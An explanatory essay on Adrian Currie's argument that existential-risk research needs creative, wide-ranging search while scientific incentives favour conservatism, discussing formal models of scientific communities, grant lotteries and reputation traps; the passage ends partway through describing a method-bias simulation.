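# Adrian Currie's case for a more creative science of existential risk

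## What did Currie argue, and what does he mean by a creative science?

Existential risks are threats to the survival of humanity or to the most essential parts of civilisation. They include asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, but the small academic field that studies these risks concentrates on new technologies, including artificial intelligence and synthetic biology. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2019), the philosopher of science Adrian Currie argued that this field needs researchers who collectively try a wide range of ideas and methods, but that science today rewards people for staying close to what their colleagues already accept.

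Currie's argument belongs to the social epistemology of science, the study of how the organisation of scientific communities affects what they come to know. Philosophers in this tradition focus on the community rather than on what an individual scientist should believe. They ask who pays for research, who sees whose results and which kinds of work bring a job or a reputation, and whether the community learns more or less as a result.

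### Where the argument came from

Currie's earlier work concerned geology, palaeontology and archaeology, sciences that reconstruct events from thin evidence. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge then employed him to study how the culture of science affects our ability to understand and prevent rare disasters. He left after two years, in 2018, for a lectureship at Exeter. In a parting interview with CRASSH, Cambridge's humanities research centre, Currie said his main worry had been how interdisciplinary the project was, but that he had found plenty of space for such work, given the right organisation and people. His experience is slight evidence that the problem he went on to describe has local exceptions.

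The question predates Currie's appointment. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022) traces it to the spring of 2012, when Huw Price was planning CSER with the astronomer Martin Rees and the programmer Jaan Tallinn. Price remarked to Rees that some of the issues they wanted to study had a reputation for being "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and thought the project mattered because serious risks might go unexamined if they looked disreputable. The founders hoped that Cambridge's good reputation would offset this.

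Three years later the Templeton World Charity Foundation funded a CSER project called Managing Extreme Technological Risk, and one of its five strands dealt with "the culture of science". The founders wrote in their application that anyone looking for extreme risks must search widely, because missing a real one could do so much harm, and that science is bad at this. They also conceded that far more fringe proposals have failed than have later succeeded. Currie presented his paper at CSER's 2017 workshop on the theme. The founders had therefore said in the application that science is too conservative for this subject before Currie set out his reasons for thinking so, which is some reason to examine those reasons closely.

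The paper appeared in a special issue of a philosophy of science journal. Currie's introduction to the issue, *Creativity, conservativeness & the social epistemology of science* (2018), describes the six papers as attempts to answer "promotion questions", which are about what features shape a scientific community and which of these features people could change to help it produce better knowledge.

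### The argument in outline

Currie starts from what he calls an epistemic situation, meaning the challenges an investigation faces in producing knowledge and the resources it has for meeting them. A biologist who works on fruit flies can run fine-grained experiments repeatedly. A team that tests a drug on people cannot do invasive laboratory work on them, so it runs randomised trials instead. Currie argues that a good way to organise research in one situation may therefore not be good in another.

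1. Some epistemic situations call for a creative community, one that explores many widely spaced answers and approaches.
2. Research on existential risk is in such a situation, because its subject matter is mostly unprecedented, complex and poorly mapped.
3. The incentives of present-day science, such as grants, peer review and the competition for jobs, favour conservatism: a tendency to examine answers close to the accepted ones.
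4. Science is therefore badly adapted to existential risk.
5. Even a little knowledge that might lower the chance of human extinction is worth having, so researchers should find out which incentives cause the conservatism and try changing them.

Currie uses "conservatism" in a non-political sense, and he doesn't object to it in general. He leaves open that it may be the best policy in most of science, so the success of patient, incremental research in another field doesn't refute him. A critic has to show that existential risk doesn't need a wide search (step 2) or that science doesn't discourage one (step 3). Steps 2 and 3 are empirical claims, which Currie supports with informal description rather than measurement. For step 5, he offers a list of suspected causes, which he calls speculative and surely incomplete, and leaves the choice of remedies to later work.

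Currie defines an existential risk, idiosyncratically by his own account, as a threat to the existence of whatever bears the risk. A pedestrian takes a personal existential risk when crossing the road, and the human species takes one when it amasses nuclear weapons. Catastrophic risks are defined by scale, which one might measure in deaths or money. The field concentrates on the largest of these, human extinction or the loss of crucial aspects of civilisation.

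Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote some of the field's founding papers, uses a different definition, which Currie quotes. It counts a risk as existential if it could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or if it could cause the "drastic destruction" of that life's chances of developing in a desirable way. If everybody survived but humanity permanently lost its prospects, Bostrom would call that an existential catastrophe, while Currie would do so only if something identifiable, such as a civilisation, had ceased to exist. Human extinction would count for Currie even if another intelligent species from Earth flourished afterwards, but it might not count for Bostrom. Currie sees no need for a single official definition so long as each discussion is clear about its own. His argument depends little on the choice, although only Bostrom's definition requires researchers to judge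 which futures are desirable.

### Hot and cold search

"Creativity" has many meanings, and Currie picks one that applies to communities as well as individuals. He pictures the possible answers or approaches to a problem as places in a solution space. Creativity, in his account, depends on how researchers move from one place to the next.

Most people asked for the next number in the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 will say 9, but other rules fit equally well. Currie takes two from the philosopher John Norton. The odd primes with 1 put in front give 11, and the decimal expansion of 359/2645 gives 2. People say 9 because of their priors, the probabilities they give to propositions before seeing new evidence, which favour familiar patterns. In a cold search, a person starts at 9 and works methodically through nearby answers. In a hot search, they give their priors less weight and jump between answers, so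 they might try 2 early, even if a similar guess had failed before. The terms come from physics, where high-energy molecules jump about erratically and colder ones move slowly.

Currie adapted the idea from Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017), *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*. They suggest that human childhood lasts so long because it gives people a period of broad exploration before they settle down to exploit what they know. To test this, they used a machine that lights up and plays music when someone puts the right blocks on it. They told participants that "blicketness" makes the machine go. In one condition, the training showed that a single block was enough. In the condition relevant here, the machine worked only when two particular blocks were on it together, a rule that adults find less natural. Everyone then saw three new blocks,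 D, E and F, with evidence that fitted either rule. F alone could be a blicket, or both D and F could be. Anyone who had learned the two-block rule should call D a blicket.

Among the four-year-olds trained on that rule, 92% did, compared with 56% of children aged six and seven, 60% of those aged nine to eleven, 28% of those aged twelve to fourteen and 25% of adults. The three middle groups, 266 children in all, were new to the study, while the results for the youngest children and the adults came from an earlier experiment with the same method. When participants had to choose blocks to start the machine themselves, adolescents and adults again tended to choose single blocks, so they weren't merely using the strange word differently.

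In a second experiment, participants watched dolls play on or avoid slightly risky toys, then explained the dolls' behavior. Adults tend to attribute such behavior to the doll's character even when the evidence points to the toy. Twelve- to fourteen-year-olds gave up that assumption more readily than adults or six-year-olds did, so openness to unlikely ideas evidently depends on the subject as well as on age. *Development of Elective Flexibility and Related Cognitive Functions Across Three Cultures* (2026) cites a range of studies in which children explore more than adults, but describes the developmental evidence as conflicting. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* (2025) reports an ongoing dispute over whether younger or older children explore more broadly.

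None of this hurts Currie's argument much, since it relies on the distinction between the two kinds of search and not on a theory of childhood, but two details of the psychology do matter. Gopnik and colleagues point out that the best way to find an optimum is often to start with a broad, "hot" search and gradually "cool" to a narrower one. On that view, a young field should search more widely than a mature one, and the right temperature changes over time. They also separate two reasons why a learner might search broadly: the learner may have weak expectations, or may have strong ones and be willing to set them aside. Currie measures how distant a solution is by the searcher's own priors, so someone with no expectations has no distant solutions to try. It is unclear whether his definition makes that person creative or merely uninformed.

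### Creative people and creative communities

Currie defines creativity separately for individuals and populations. A person is more creative the more likely they are to attempt a distant solution. A population is more creative the more likely its members, taken together, are to explore a wide solution space. One kind of creativity can occur without the other, as a made-up case shows.

Six researchers face a problem with ten possible approaches, and each has time to try two. If they all share the same priors and search coldly, trying only the approaches they already favour, they all try the same two, and the community covers 2 of the 10. Currie calls it pooling when many researchers gather in one small part of the space. If the six are instead three pairs with different favourites, the community covers 6, even though everybody still searches coldly. If all six share a favourite again but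 search more boldly, each tries the favourite and then picks one of the other nine at random, so some picks may coincide. The chance that all six miss any given one of those nine is (8/9)⁶, or about 49%, so the expected coverage is 1 + 9 × (1 − (8/9)⁶), or about 5.6.

So a community can be creative without creative members. Spreading out the starting points roughly triples the coverage, and so does making everybody bolder.

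A funder who wants breadth could bring together cautious people with different training, without seeking out adventurous ones. Communication also matters. If the six bold researchers told one another their choices and avoided duplicates, they would cover 7. Currie adds that a community of hot searchers may gain little if it loses the record of what its members have already tried.

A creative search also differs from an exhaustive one, which covers every possible solution. Both kinds of community could eventually try all ten approaches, but the conservative one would start with its favourites and work slowly outwards, while the creative one would sample distant approaches first and fill in the gaps later. The order matters when time or money runs out before the search is complete.

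Currie admits that his definition doesn't easily distinguish a creative search from a chaotic one. A crank who tries far-fetched ideas at random would score well on it. The definition also leaves out the ingenuity of people with a trained sense for which outlandish tricks might work, and the creativity in a careful cold search. He also doesn't think that hot search is always riskier. It often takes more resources, but where nobody knows which region holds the good answers, staying near the starting point may be just as risky.

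His real-life example comes from palaeontology. For over a century, specialists divided the dinosaurs into two great groups, the "bird-hipped" Ornithischia and the "lizard-hipped" Saurischia, and sorted early fossils into one or the other. In 2017 Matthew Baron and two colleagues re-analysed a wide set of anatomical characters and arrived at a family tree with a very different basic division. Critics led by Max Langer ran their own analysis and recovered the traditional tree. Baron's team said that this result had only very weak support and could not statistically rule out the new tree. Currie doesn't take sides. He argues that the base of the tree is now an open question, so researchers can pursue hypotheses that the old division excluded.

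The case shows well how a shared assumption can confine a whole field. It is weaker support for changing incentives, because Baron's team made the challenge within ordinary science, under existing incentives, and published it in *Nature*, one of the most prestigious journals.

### Two kinds of model

Currie draws on formal models that treat scientists as agents following simple rules, often in pursuit of credit. In bandit models, named after the slot machine, each agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which pays better, and has only past results to go on. An agent who settles early may get stuck with the worse lever, but one who keeps experimenting gives up some winnings. In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman added a network that determines who sees whose results. Limiting what agents can see may keep the community from settling too soon, which makes the group more exploratory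 without changing anyone's character. This doesn't justify secrecy in general, since *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman's 2025 survey, finds no unequivocal answer to whether more connections help a community form reliable beliefs.

Two levers give a very small solution space. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon 2009) uses a larger one, a grid of 10,201 patches. Each patch represents one approach to a research topic, and its height represents how significant that approach's findings would be. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills. The agents start on the flat ground and can't see the whole landscape. "Controls" ignore everyone else as they climb. "Followers" prefer neighbouring patches that others have already explored, and "mavericks" prefer unexplored ones.

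| Type of agent | Runs in which 10 agents found both peaks | Average rounds needed when they did | Share of significant patches that 400 agents visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 24% after 500 rounds |
| Followers | 0% | none succeeded | 17% after 1,000 rounds |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 90% after 200 rounds |

Adding 10 mavericks to 400 followers raised the followers' figure from 17% to 28%, partly because the mavericks' trails led stuck followers to new patches. Mavericks move only to adjacent patches, so they are not hot searchers in Currie's sense. Like the three cautious pairs above, they spread out by avoiding one another's tracks.

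The figures depend heavily on the set-up. Research costs nothing in this model, but Weisberg and Muldoon expect real mavericks to be expensive, so they recommend a mixture with few of them. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, reply that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and that errors led to the conclusion in favour of mixing. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, also finds some of the modelling choices implausible, but in her own landscape, combining explorers with followers does help, under one restriction. The models make it credible that a community can get stuck because of how its members respond to one another. They can't be used to work out how many mavericks a real field should have, and Currie wants them read alongside detailed descriptions of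 particular epistemic situations.

### Well-adapted science

Most of this modelling examines how well scientists do under given conditions. Currie asks instead whether the conditions suit the job. He calls a scientific community well adapted to the extent that its incentives promote the research outcomes people want, given the epistemic situation. Scientists who adapt skilfully to bad incentives don't make science well adapted, because they will publish plenty and win grants, but the community may still learn little about what it set out to study.

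He contrasts this with the "well-ordered" science of the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who asks which research a society should pursue. In Kitcher's answer, ideal deliberators weigh three things: what suitably informed people would want from research, how efficiently each programme would deliver it, and the programme's financial cost and ethical drawbacks. Currie objects that the deliberators can't treat efficiency, cost and ethical drawbacks as fixed, because these depend partly on how people have organised science, and people can reorganise it.

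A panel might turn down a joint project by virologists and political scientists on engineered pandemics, even though its members agree that the topic matters. They expect slow progress because the leading journals in both disciplines would reject the papers and the junior staff would leave for safer careers. Given those facts, the panel may be choosing sensibly, and science could be well ordered in Kitcher's sense. Currie would ask why the journals and the job market work that way, and whether the project would still look like poor value if they worked differently.

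A defender of Kitcher could answer that ideal deliberators would also think about journals and careers, and would count reform among their options. The disagreement would then be only one of emphasis. Even so, Currie's version makes it easier to see that a project may score low because of the incentives under which it would have to run, which a ranking of projects can easily miss.

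## Does the organisation of science discourage creative search?

Currie's claim that science rewards cold search builds on work by the philosopher Kyle Stanford. Stanford had argued that scientists repeatedly fail to think of good rivals to the theories they hold, and that today's scientists are probably missing some too. Critics replied that modern scientific communities are larger and better connected than earlier ones, so they should miss fewer. Stanford responded in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015) that the three biggest changes in how science works have all tended to make scientists miss more.

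### From amateurs to grant applicants

Until the mid-nineteenth century, few people in Europe or the United States earned a living from research. Most researchers relied on private money, a patron or another occupation. Charles Darwin, for example, was a gentleman amateur, and Gregor Mendel was a monk. Patrons sometimes made demands, but few knew enough to dictate a theory or a method, and different patrons wanted different things. Once science became a profession, a researcher's income depended on what other researchers thought of the work.

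After the Second World War, governments began to fund academic science through competitive proposals for particular projects, which other scientists review. Stanford regards this as historically unprecedented. Earlier professional scientists had to impress their peers with results but could reach those results however they liked, whereas a grant applicant has to convince a panel beforehand that their approach is sensible. The physicist Luis Alvarez said that no group of peers would have approved the 72-inch bubble chamber he built.

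"Big science" followed, with its costly instruments and large teams. A joint proposal can only be as bold as its most cautious partner will accept. Junior researchers spend years on a senior scientist's programme, so a senior scientist who pursues a strange idea risks the junior researchers' careers too.

Stanford's main figures come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research. The median age at which researchers with a PhD first led a project funded by an NIH research grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. People under 40 received more than half of the competitive awards in 1980 and less than 17% in 2003.

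These figures are old, and they measure seniority rather than caution. They are evidence of conservatism only if younger scientists are more adventurous, as Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, believed. Heesen's *The credit incentive to be a maverick* cites a 2016 analysis by Sinatra and colleagues suggesting that a scientist's high-impact papers fall at random points in their career. Impact isn't the same as novelty, so Kuhn may still be right, but older grant-holders are weak evidence of more timid research.

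Stanford also relies on what scientists and officials say. In a survey from the 1980s, two-thirds of applicants to the National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed that it was unlikely to fund high-risk exploratory research. Stanford concedes that disappointed applicants have an obvious motive to say so, and therefore finds it more striking that administrators agree. Raynard Kington, while acting director of the NIH, said that its system was good at ruling out bad research but probably discouraged "really transformative" work.

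Nobody measured how widely scientists searched before and after each change in this history. Professionalisation also let in people from outside the wealthy classes, which may have widened the range of starting points. Stanford grants that such gains are hard to weigh against the losses. The history is good evidence that researchers came to depend more on their peers, but it leaves open whether they also searched more narrowly.

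Whether narrower search is a loss depends partly on how good current theories are. Scientific realists hold that the best theories are at least roughly true, which would leave fewer superior rivals to find. Stanford accepts that conservatism should worry realists less than it worries him. Currie's journal issue includes a paper on this point, Dellsén's *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?* One reason to answer no is that even when a serious search for rivals fails, it strengthens the case for the accepted theory.

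### How reviewers treat unusual work

Experiments on reviewers give more direct evidence than the history does. Stanford describes one from 1977 in which Michael Mahoney found that referees were more likely to recommend a manuscript, and rated its methods more highly, when it agreed with their presumed theoretical views. In 2000, Resch and colleagues gave reviewers fictitious studies of medical treatments. The reviewers preferred the studies that supported conventional treatments, although the evidence for the unorthodox ones was equally strong. A reviewer may reasonably want more evidence before believing in an unlikely treatment. Mahoney's referees are harder to excuse, because the quality of a study's methods doesn't depend on its result.

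Both experiments dealt with finished work. For grants, Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* draws on a 2016 study by Boudreau and colleagues, who compared each proposal's key terms with those in the existing literature. Reviewers' scores were highest when about half the terms were new, and fell steeply once more than 70% were. This fits Currie's claim about distant solutions quite well, but it contradicts the cruder complaint that panels reward only repetition. The low scores are a fault only if the very novel proposals were as promising as the rest, which is difficult to establish for research that nobody has done.

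Asking reviewers to be braver may not help much, because they have only current knowledge to judge a proposal against. Stanford cites a study of the European Research Council by Terttu Luukkonen, who found that peer review constrained innovative work even though the council set out to fund it.

### Currie's ten causes

Currie extends Stanford's account into a list of ten sources of conservatism.

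| Source | How it might discourage hot search |
|---|---|
| Peer review | Success depends on pleasing peers, and review slows down funding and publication |
| Centralised funding | Money tends to go to large, safe projects |
| Uniform publishing standards | Researchers aim for the kinds of result that journals will print |
| The public eye | Miscommunication can lead to overreaction or a loss of trust |
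| Crowded job market | Researchers look for the safest bets |
| Explicit success criteria for grants | Exploratory work is difficult to sell |
| Disciplinary focus | Work across disciplines can damage a career, especially early on |
| Informal gatekeeping | Gossip can ruin the reputation of anyone who takes up a disreputable idea |
| Training | Students absorb a tacit consensus about which questions are legitimate |
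| Inheritance between laboratories | Students may find cautious successes easier to repeat than bold ones |

Currie calls the list speculative and says he may have misunderstood some entries. The ten entries also aren't independent evidence, since peer review, centralised funding and explicit success criteria all belong to the same grant system. The entry on the public eye describes a real difficulty, but Currie doesn't explain how it would make anyone search more coldly.

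The mechanism is clearer in the entry on disciplines. The leading journals in a field mostly publish on that field's core questions, so work that combines two fields ends up in less prestigious journals and counts for less when its author applies for a job. Currie cites a 2016 study by Bromham and colleagues to support his view that institutions often discourage interdisciplinary work despite claims to the contrary. He takes from Foster and colleagues (2015) the idea that scientists choose problems partly to win recognition and improve their position. If so, the lower prestige of interdisciplinary work will affect which problems they choose.

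Currie's evidence on the job market comes from a 2017 *Nature* editorial. Three-quarters of the more than 5,000 early-career scientists in a survey intended to stay in science, but only three or four in every hundred British PhD students would get a permanent university post. Currie thinks that few people facing those odds will lower their chances further by taking on a revolutionary project. But some might do the opposite, since a risky project may offer a better chance of a job if a merely solid record almost never wins one.

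Currie deliberately doesn't separate causes of conservatism that are particular to today's institutions from those that would arise in any community that produces knowledge. Bedessem (2019), in *Two conceptions of the sources of conservatism in scientific research*, takes up this distinction and looks for sources of conservatism inherent in research. For example, a laboratory that has spent years on one technique would find it hard to switch even if it needed nobody's approval. The more conservatism comes from difficulties like this, the less a change in incentives can achieve.

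### Reputation traps

The gatekeeping entry refers to Huw Price's idea of a reputation trap. A subject is in one when it has such a bad reputation that anyone who considers it with an open mind risks getting a bad reputation too. Researchers then stay away, and their absence looks like further proof that there is nothing to find.

Price illustrates this with cold fusion. In 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons reported excess heat from what they took to be nuclear reactions near room temperature. Other laboratories failed to replicate the result, and the subject became a standard example of bad science. Price argues that a failure to replicate is only a provisional reason for doubt, so later reports of success deserve a look. But most scientists dismissed those reports because they already regarded cold fusion as pseudoscience, on the strength of the 1989 failures. Price thinks this circular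 reasoning is especially harmful where wrongly dismissing an idea would do far more damage than wrongly investigating it, as with a cheap source of clean energy or an early warning of catastrophe.

Price's own experience shows how hard it is to tell a reputation trap from a deserved bad reputation. In 2011 he bet a physicist friend a dinner on which of two unlikely Italian claims would hold up. The friend chose a report of neutrinos travelling faster than light, because respectable scientists had made it. Price chose the claim of Andrea Rossi, an engineer who said he had a working cold fusion reactor. The neutrino result turned out to come from a badly fitted optical cable, so respectability was a poor guide. But Rossi's claim fared little better. Price found the evidence for it increasingly persuasive in 2015, but he had lost much of that confidence by the end of 2017, after court documents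 emerged and he watched a demonstration in Stockholm. Scientists who ignored Rossi may therefore have avoided wasting time, even if their reasons for ignoring him were poor.

A technology can also get a bad name even when nobody thinks the science is false. Currie's example is SPICE, a British project on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), whose field experiment was cancelled. In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh summarise the lesson Currie drew, which is that people who govern research should consider how their decisions affect the incentives of scientists more widely. In his paper on existential risk, Currie adds that a field can quickly lose researchers and money once its technology seems illegitimate. Researchers therefore have a reason to keep quiet about their field's dangers, since a warning might drive away their own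 funding.

Such a retreat isn't necessarily a loss. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh also discuss a paper by John Halstead, who finds it unclear whether geoengineering research would raise or lower existential risk overall.

### Does competition breed caution?

Two models in Currie's journal issue examine how careers and credit affect risk-taking, and both complicate his list. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, models which laboratories survive to train the next generation rather than what scientists choose.

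The model starts with 100 laboratories, each equally likely to be cautious or bold. A cautious laboratory succeeds in 80% of its projects and earns one unit of credit each time. A bold one earns 2 to 20 units per success, depending on the run, but succeeds less often. Its success rate is cx² − f, or zero if that is negative, where x is a random number between 0 and 1. With c = 0.2 and f = 0.02, a bold laboratory succeeds at most 18% of the time, and nearly a third never succeed. After each round, the oldest laboratory in one random sample closes, and the one with the most credit in another sample founds a new laboratory like itself, as when a former student sets up on their own. O'Connor ran each setting 1,000 times, for 1,000 rounds each time.

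Bold laboratories took over more often than their average earnings would suggest. When a bold success was worth 10 units, they earned about 0.5 units a round on average, against 0.8 for cautious ones, yet each kind took over equally often. When a bold success was worth nearly 16 units, the two kinds earned the same on average, but bold laboratories took over in every run.

A simpler made-up case shows why. Ten cautious laboratories each earn 8 units, while ten bold ones each have a 10% chance of earning 50 and otherwise earn nothing. The bold laboratories earn only 5 on average. But the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so the top performer is usually bold. If only the best laboratories get to train successors, bold ones become more common. Fiercer competition helped the bold laboratories in O'Connor's model for the same reason.

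Currie takes this as a warning against assuming that more competition makes scientists more conservative. His point about the crowded job market could still be right, because it concerns individual choices. Fear may make researchers cautious even while selection favours the few who take risks and succeed. O'Connor also points out that the model leaves out the pressure on young researchers to publish quickly.

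Currie's tenth entry comes from another part of the same paper. A student can easily document another species of salamander after a supervisor has shown how, but Einstein's students couldn't repeat his success. In O'Connor's model, bold laboratories tended to take over when they could pass on their success rates, but cautious ones did much better when each new bold laboratory drew a fresh rate. Currie thinks it likely that bold success is harder to inherit, and that seems right. But there was already no inheritance in the runs with payoffs of 10 and 16 units, so a large enough reward can outweigh this disadvantage.

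The model also doesn't represent a solution space. If the students of one risk-taking laboratory filled a field with variations on its one big result, O'Connor would count that as a success for risk-taking, but Currie would call it pooling.

Heesen instead models how researchers choose projects. A researcher picks a project with a chance of success p and an impact c if it succeeds, and these determine the speed λ at which they can finish such projects. More certain or more important projects take longer. If credit is proportional to impact, expected credit per unit of time is p × c × λ. Heesen proves that, under fairly general assumptions, exactly one combination maximises it. A researcher who cares only about credit will therefore choose the degree of boldness that earns them the most credit given their skills. There is no reason to expect these individual choices to produce a mix of bold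 and cautious researchers that suits the community.

Suppose that λ = 1 − p − c. The best choice is then p = c = 1/3. If new prizes make credit proportional to the square of impact, the best choice becomes c = 1/2 and p = 1/4, so the researcher aims higher and fails more often. Prizes can make people bolder, but they push everyone in the same direction. In Heesen's own example, the same change raises a cautious researcher's target for impact from 0.38 to 0.53 and a bold one's from 0.52 to 0.64. A funder who wanted half the field to take risks and the other half to consolidate couldn't reliably achieve that through rewards alone.

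This is less of a problem for Currie than for someone who has an ideal ratio of mavericks in mind, since making everyone bolder can widen a search. But Michael Strevens has argued that giving credit in proportion to impact spreads researchers well across different problems. Heesen also notes that extra rewards for high impact would depart from that rule, so a policy meant to make researchers bolder might narrow the search.

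### Grants by lottery

If reviewers' judgement is the problem, funders could rely on it less. Avin tested this by adding a funding agency to a landscape model like Weisberg and Muldoon's. Simulated scientists hold grants for two to seven years and then compete with newcomers for the next round. Under "peer review", the agency picks the most valuable proposals, but it can only assess those within two steps of work that somebody has already done. Under a lottery, it picks at random. Completing a project uses up the value of that patch of the landscape, and in some runs a major discovery also lowers the value of similar projects and creates a new hill of valuable projects elsewhere.

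Over 50 simulated years, the lottery produced considerably more valuable results than peer review on large landscapes, with 10,000 or more possible projects. Its advantage shrank as reviewers could see further. A mixed scheme spent half the money on the best visible proposals and the other half on proposals drawn at random from beyond the reviewers' view. It stayed ahead of peer review even when reviewers could see four or five steps away.

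Several of the model's assumptions favour the lottery. All scientists in the model are equally able and every funded project is completed, so random selection never wastes money on incompetence. Its reviewers have no opinion about distant proposals, whereas real reviewers can often make an informed guess. Avin says that nobody should base policy directly on a single idealised model.

Some funders had begun to use lotteries anyway. Avin's *Mavericks and Lotteries* (2018), published in Currie's issue, reviews the arguments and names three early schemes, all meant to encourage novel ideas. New Zealand's Health Research Council started its Explorer Grants in 2013. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and a second New Zealand programme changed their procedures in 2017. The British Academy began a three-year trial in 2022, and the Prindle Institute lists the Natural Environment Research Council,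 the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Wellcome Trust among the funders that followed.

The spread of these schemes shows that a draw is workable and acceptable to funders. It is much weaker evidence that lotteries broaden research, because the draw usually comes late. At the British Academy, reviewers assess proposals as before, and the academy then holds a draw only if there are more worthy projects than it can fund. The Volkswagen Foundation first removes the weaker proposals, according to *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*, in Research Professional News. A panel then awards half the money to the proposals it likes best, and the foundation draws the other winners from those that remain. In both schemes, a proposal that reviewers find absurd never reaches the draw.

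Such trials are better suited to questions about fairness and workload than to questions about breadth. A funder can fairly easily record who wins and how many hours its panels save. To measure breadth, it would have to compare the range of topics and methods among the lottery winners with the range a panel would have chosen from the same pool. It would also need to check whether applicants submit stranger ideas when they know chance will play a part.

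The philosopher Jamie Shaw points out that even a funder that chose proposals by lottery, without a quality filter, would have to decide which ones fall within its remit, and that this decision is open to serious bias.

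## Why would existential-risk research need creative search and many methods?

Conservative incentives matter for existential-risk research only if the subject needs a wide search. Currie argues that it does, because typical existential risks share four features that make them hard to study. He doesn't claim that every existential risk has all four, or that no other subject has them.

### Four difficulties

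Many existential risks are unprecedented, and scientists usually need several examples of something before they can build a theory of it. Asteroid impacts and large eruptions have left traces in the rocks, so geologists can estimate how often they happen and how they affect climate and life. Humanity's survival is also some evidence that natural risks are low. Our species has lasted at least 100,000 years, or 1,000 centuries. If nature had a 1% chance of wiping it out each century, the chance of lasting that long would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. This argument isn't conclusive, because people can only observe a history in which humanity survived. But the record doesn't show that technologies a few decades old are safe. Researchers therefore need techniques that work with little direct evidence, such as analogies with events that partly resemble the risk.

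Existential risks also tend to involve what Currie and Kirsten Walsh call "wild" systems. The parts of a wild system depend on one another so heavily that it is hard to say what each one does, and outside shocks keep disturbing the whole. Currie's example is an extreme solar flare, which he writes could kill the roughly half a million people in the air at the time, knock out all satellites and temporarily remove the ozone layer. The final toll would depend on how trade, transport, health care and politics then failed together, and nobody can isolate those systems in a laboratory. Currie says only that researchers must find strategies for coping with this, but the example makes it fairly obvious that no single discipline has the necessary knowledge.

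Researchers don't know which risks they should consider or which questions would be fruitful. Currie calls this second-order uncertainty. In terms of the landscape models, researchers don't know how many hills there are or how far the map extends. Candidate topics already range from asteroids and nuclear politics to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. Currie concludes that the science should be exploratory and ideally have systematic ways of identifying new sources of risk.

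Finally, human extinction attracts public attention. A young science of the subject will get a lot wrong, and when a disaster is improbable, it is hard to tell whether a warning was right. People may act rashly if they take an early claim too seriously, or stop listening if several alarms come to nothing. Currie also draws on Wiener's idea of a "tragedy of the uncommons", in which people neglect very rare disasters. Unfamiliar events don't come easily to mind, and concern can fall as the number of victims rises. The courts and regulators that normally give people a reason to take precautions might also not survive the disaster.

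Currie infers that the field must communicate delicately with the public and policymakers. That is sensible, but it isn't a reason to search widely, and it may even be a reason for restraint, because a community that airs more far-fetched possibilities will probably raise more false alarms.

### Learning from conservation and palaeontology

Other sciences have faced some of these difficulties. In 1985 the biologist Michael Soulé described conservation biology as a "crisis discipline", comparing it to cancer research. A crisis discipline is united by the outcome it pursues, so anyone whose expertise helps achieve it belongs to the discipline. Conservation biology includes vets and experts in land management as well as ecologists. Its members may also have to recommend how to manage a species or habitat before they are satisfied with the theory or the data.

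Currie thinks existential-risk research is similar, except that nobody knows all the disciplines it will need. It also gets less feedback. Conservation biologists can often see whether a population recovers and change their advice if it doesn't. When an existential catastrophe doesn't happen, it can be hard to tell whether the precautions worked or the catastrophe was never likely.

Currie's model for working with scarce evidence is palaeontology. In The HPS Podcast's *Adrian Currie on 'Opportunistic Methods'*, he describes how researchers inferred from a single tooth that a platypus about a metre and a half long lived in Queensland some 10 million years ago. One tooth is useless as a statistical sample, but palaeontologists know enough about how teeth vary among mammals to draw strong conclusions from it.

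Currie contrasts palaeontologists with experimental scientists who have a reliable system and a few effective techniques. These experimental scientists, whom he calls methodological obligates, can continue the same productive line of research and reject any evidence that falls below a high standard. Palaeontologists can't be so selective, so the successful ones are methodological omnivores. They accept weaker evidence, borrow from other disciplines, devise techniques for the case at hand and work hard to fit the results together. Even master's students try out new methods. Palaeontologists also construct long narratives about the past. Researchers can test a long narrative at many points, so constructing one is less reckless than it sounds.

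The platypus example doesn't fit existential risk well, though. The inference works because people have studied the teeth of many mammals and have firm expectations about them. Existential-risk researchers can combine sources as the omnivores do, but they have no comparable record of human extinctions, so they lack the background knowledge that makes one clue so informative. The palaeontologists also succeeded by trusting their priors, whereas a hot search gives priors less weight.

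### A simulation of method bias

Currie and Avin (2019), in *Method Pluralism, Method Mismatch, & Method Bias*, used a simulation to study what happens when a community's idea of good evidence doesn't suit its problem. They distinguish two virtues of evidence, sharpness and independence. Evidence is sharp if it should greatly change how confident people are in a hypothesis. To raise a probability from 1% to 95%, for example, a result has to be about 1,900 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Pieces of evidence are independent if they rely on different background theories. Boreholes and fossil pollen can both be used to estimate past temperatures, but a mistake about heat from the Earth's core would affect only the borehole estimates. The two methods would therefore agree on a wrong temperature only if separate errors happened to match.

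Independent evidence can partly make up for a lack of sharpness. Suppose a hypothesis starts with a probability of 1%, and each of two results is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The first result raises the probability to about 9%. If the second is fully independent, it raises the probability to about 50%. If the second repeats the assumptions and errors of the first, the probability stays at about 9%.

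The simulation works as follows.

1. Each point on a grid represents a research method. Its height is the sharpness of the evidence it produces, and the distance between two points is the independence of the two methods. The independence of a larger set of methods is the area of the polygon that encloses them.
2. Agents start at random points and know only the methods nearby. In each turn, which stands for about three months of research, an agent does one of four things. It can explore, by hopping to a random point it hasn't explored. It can collect evidence with any method it knows, which makes that method slightly less sharp. It can develop methods, which takes six turns and sharpens the one at its own location and another at random. Or it can submit its evidence for publication.
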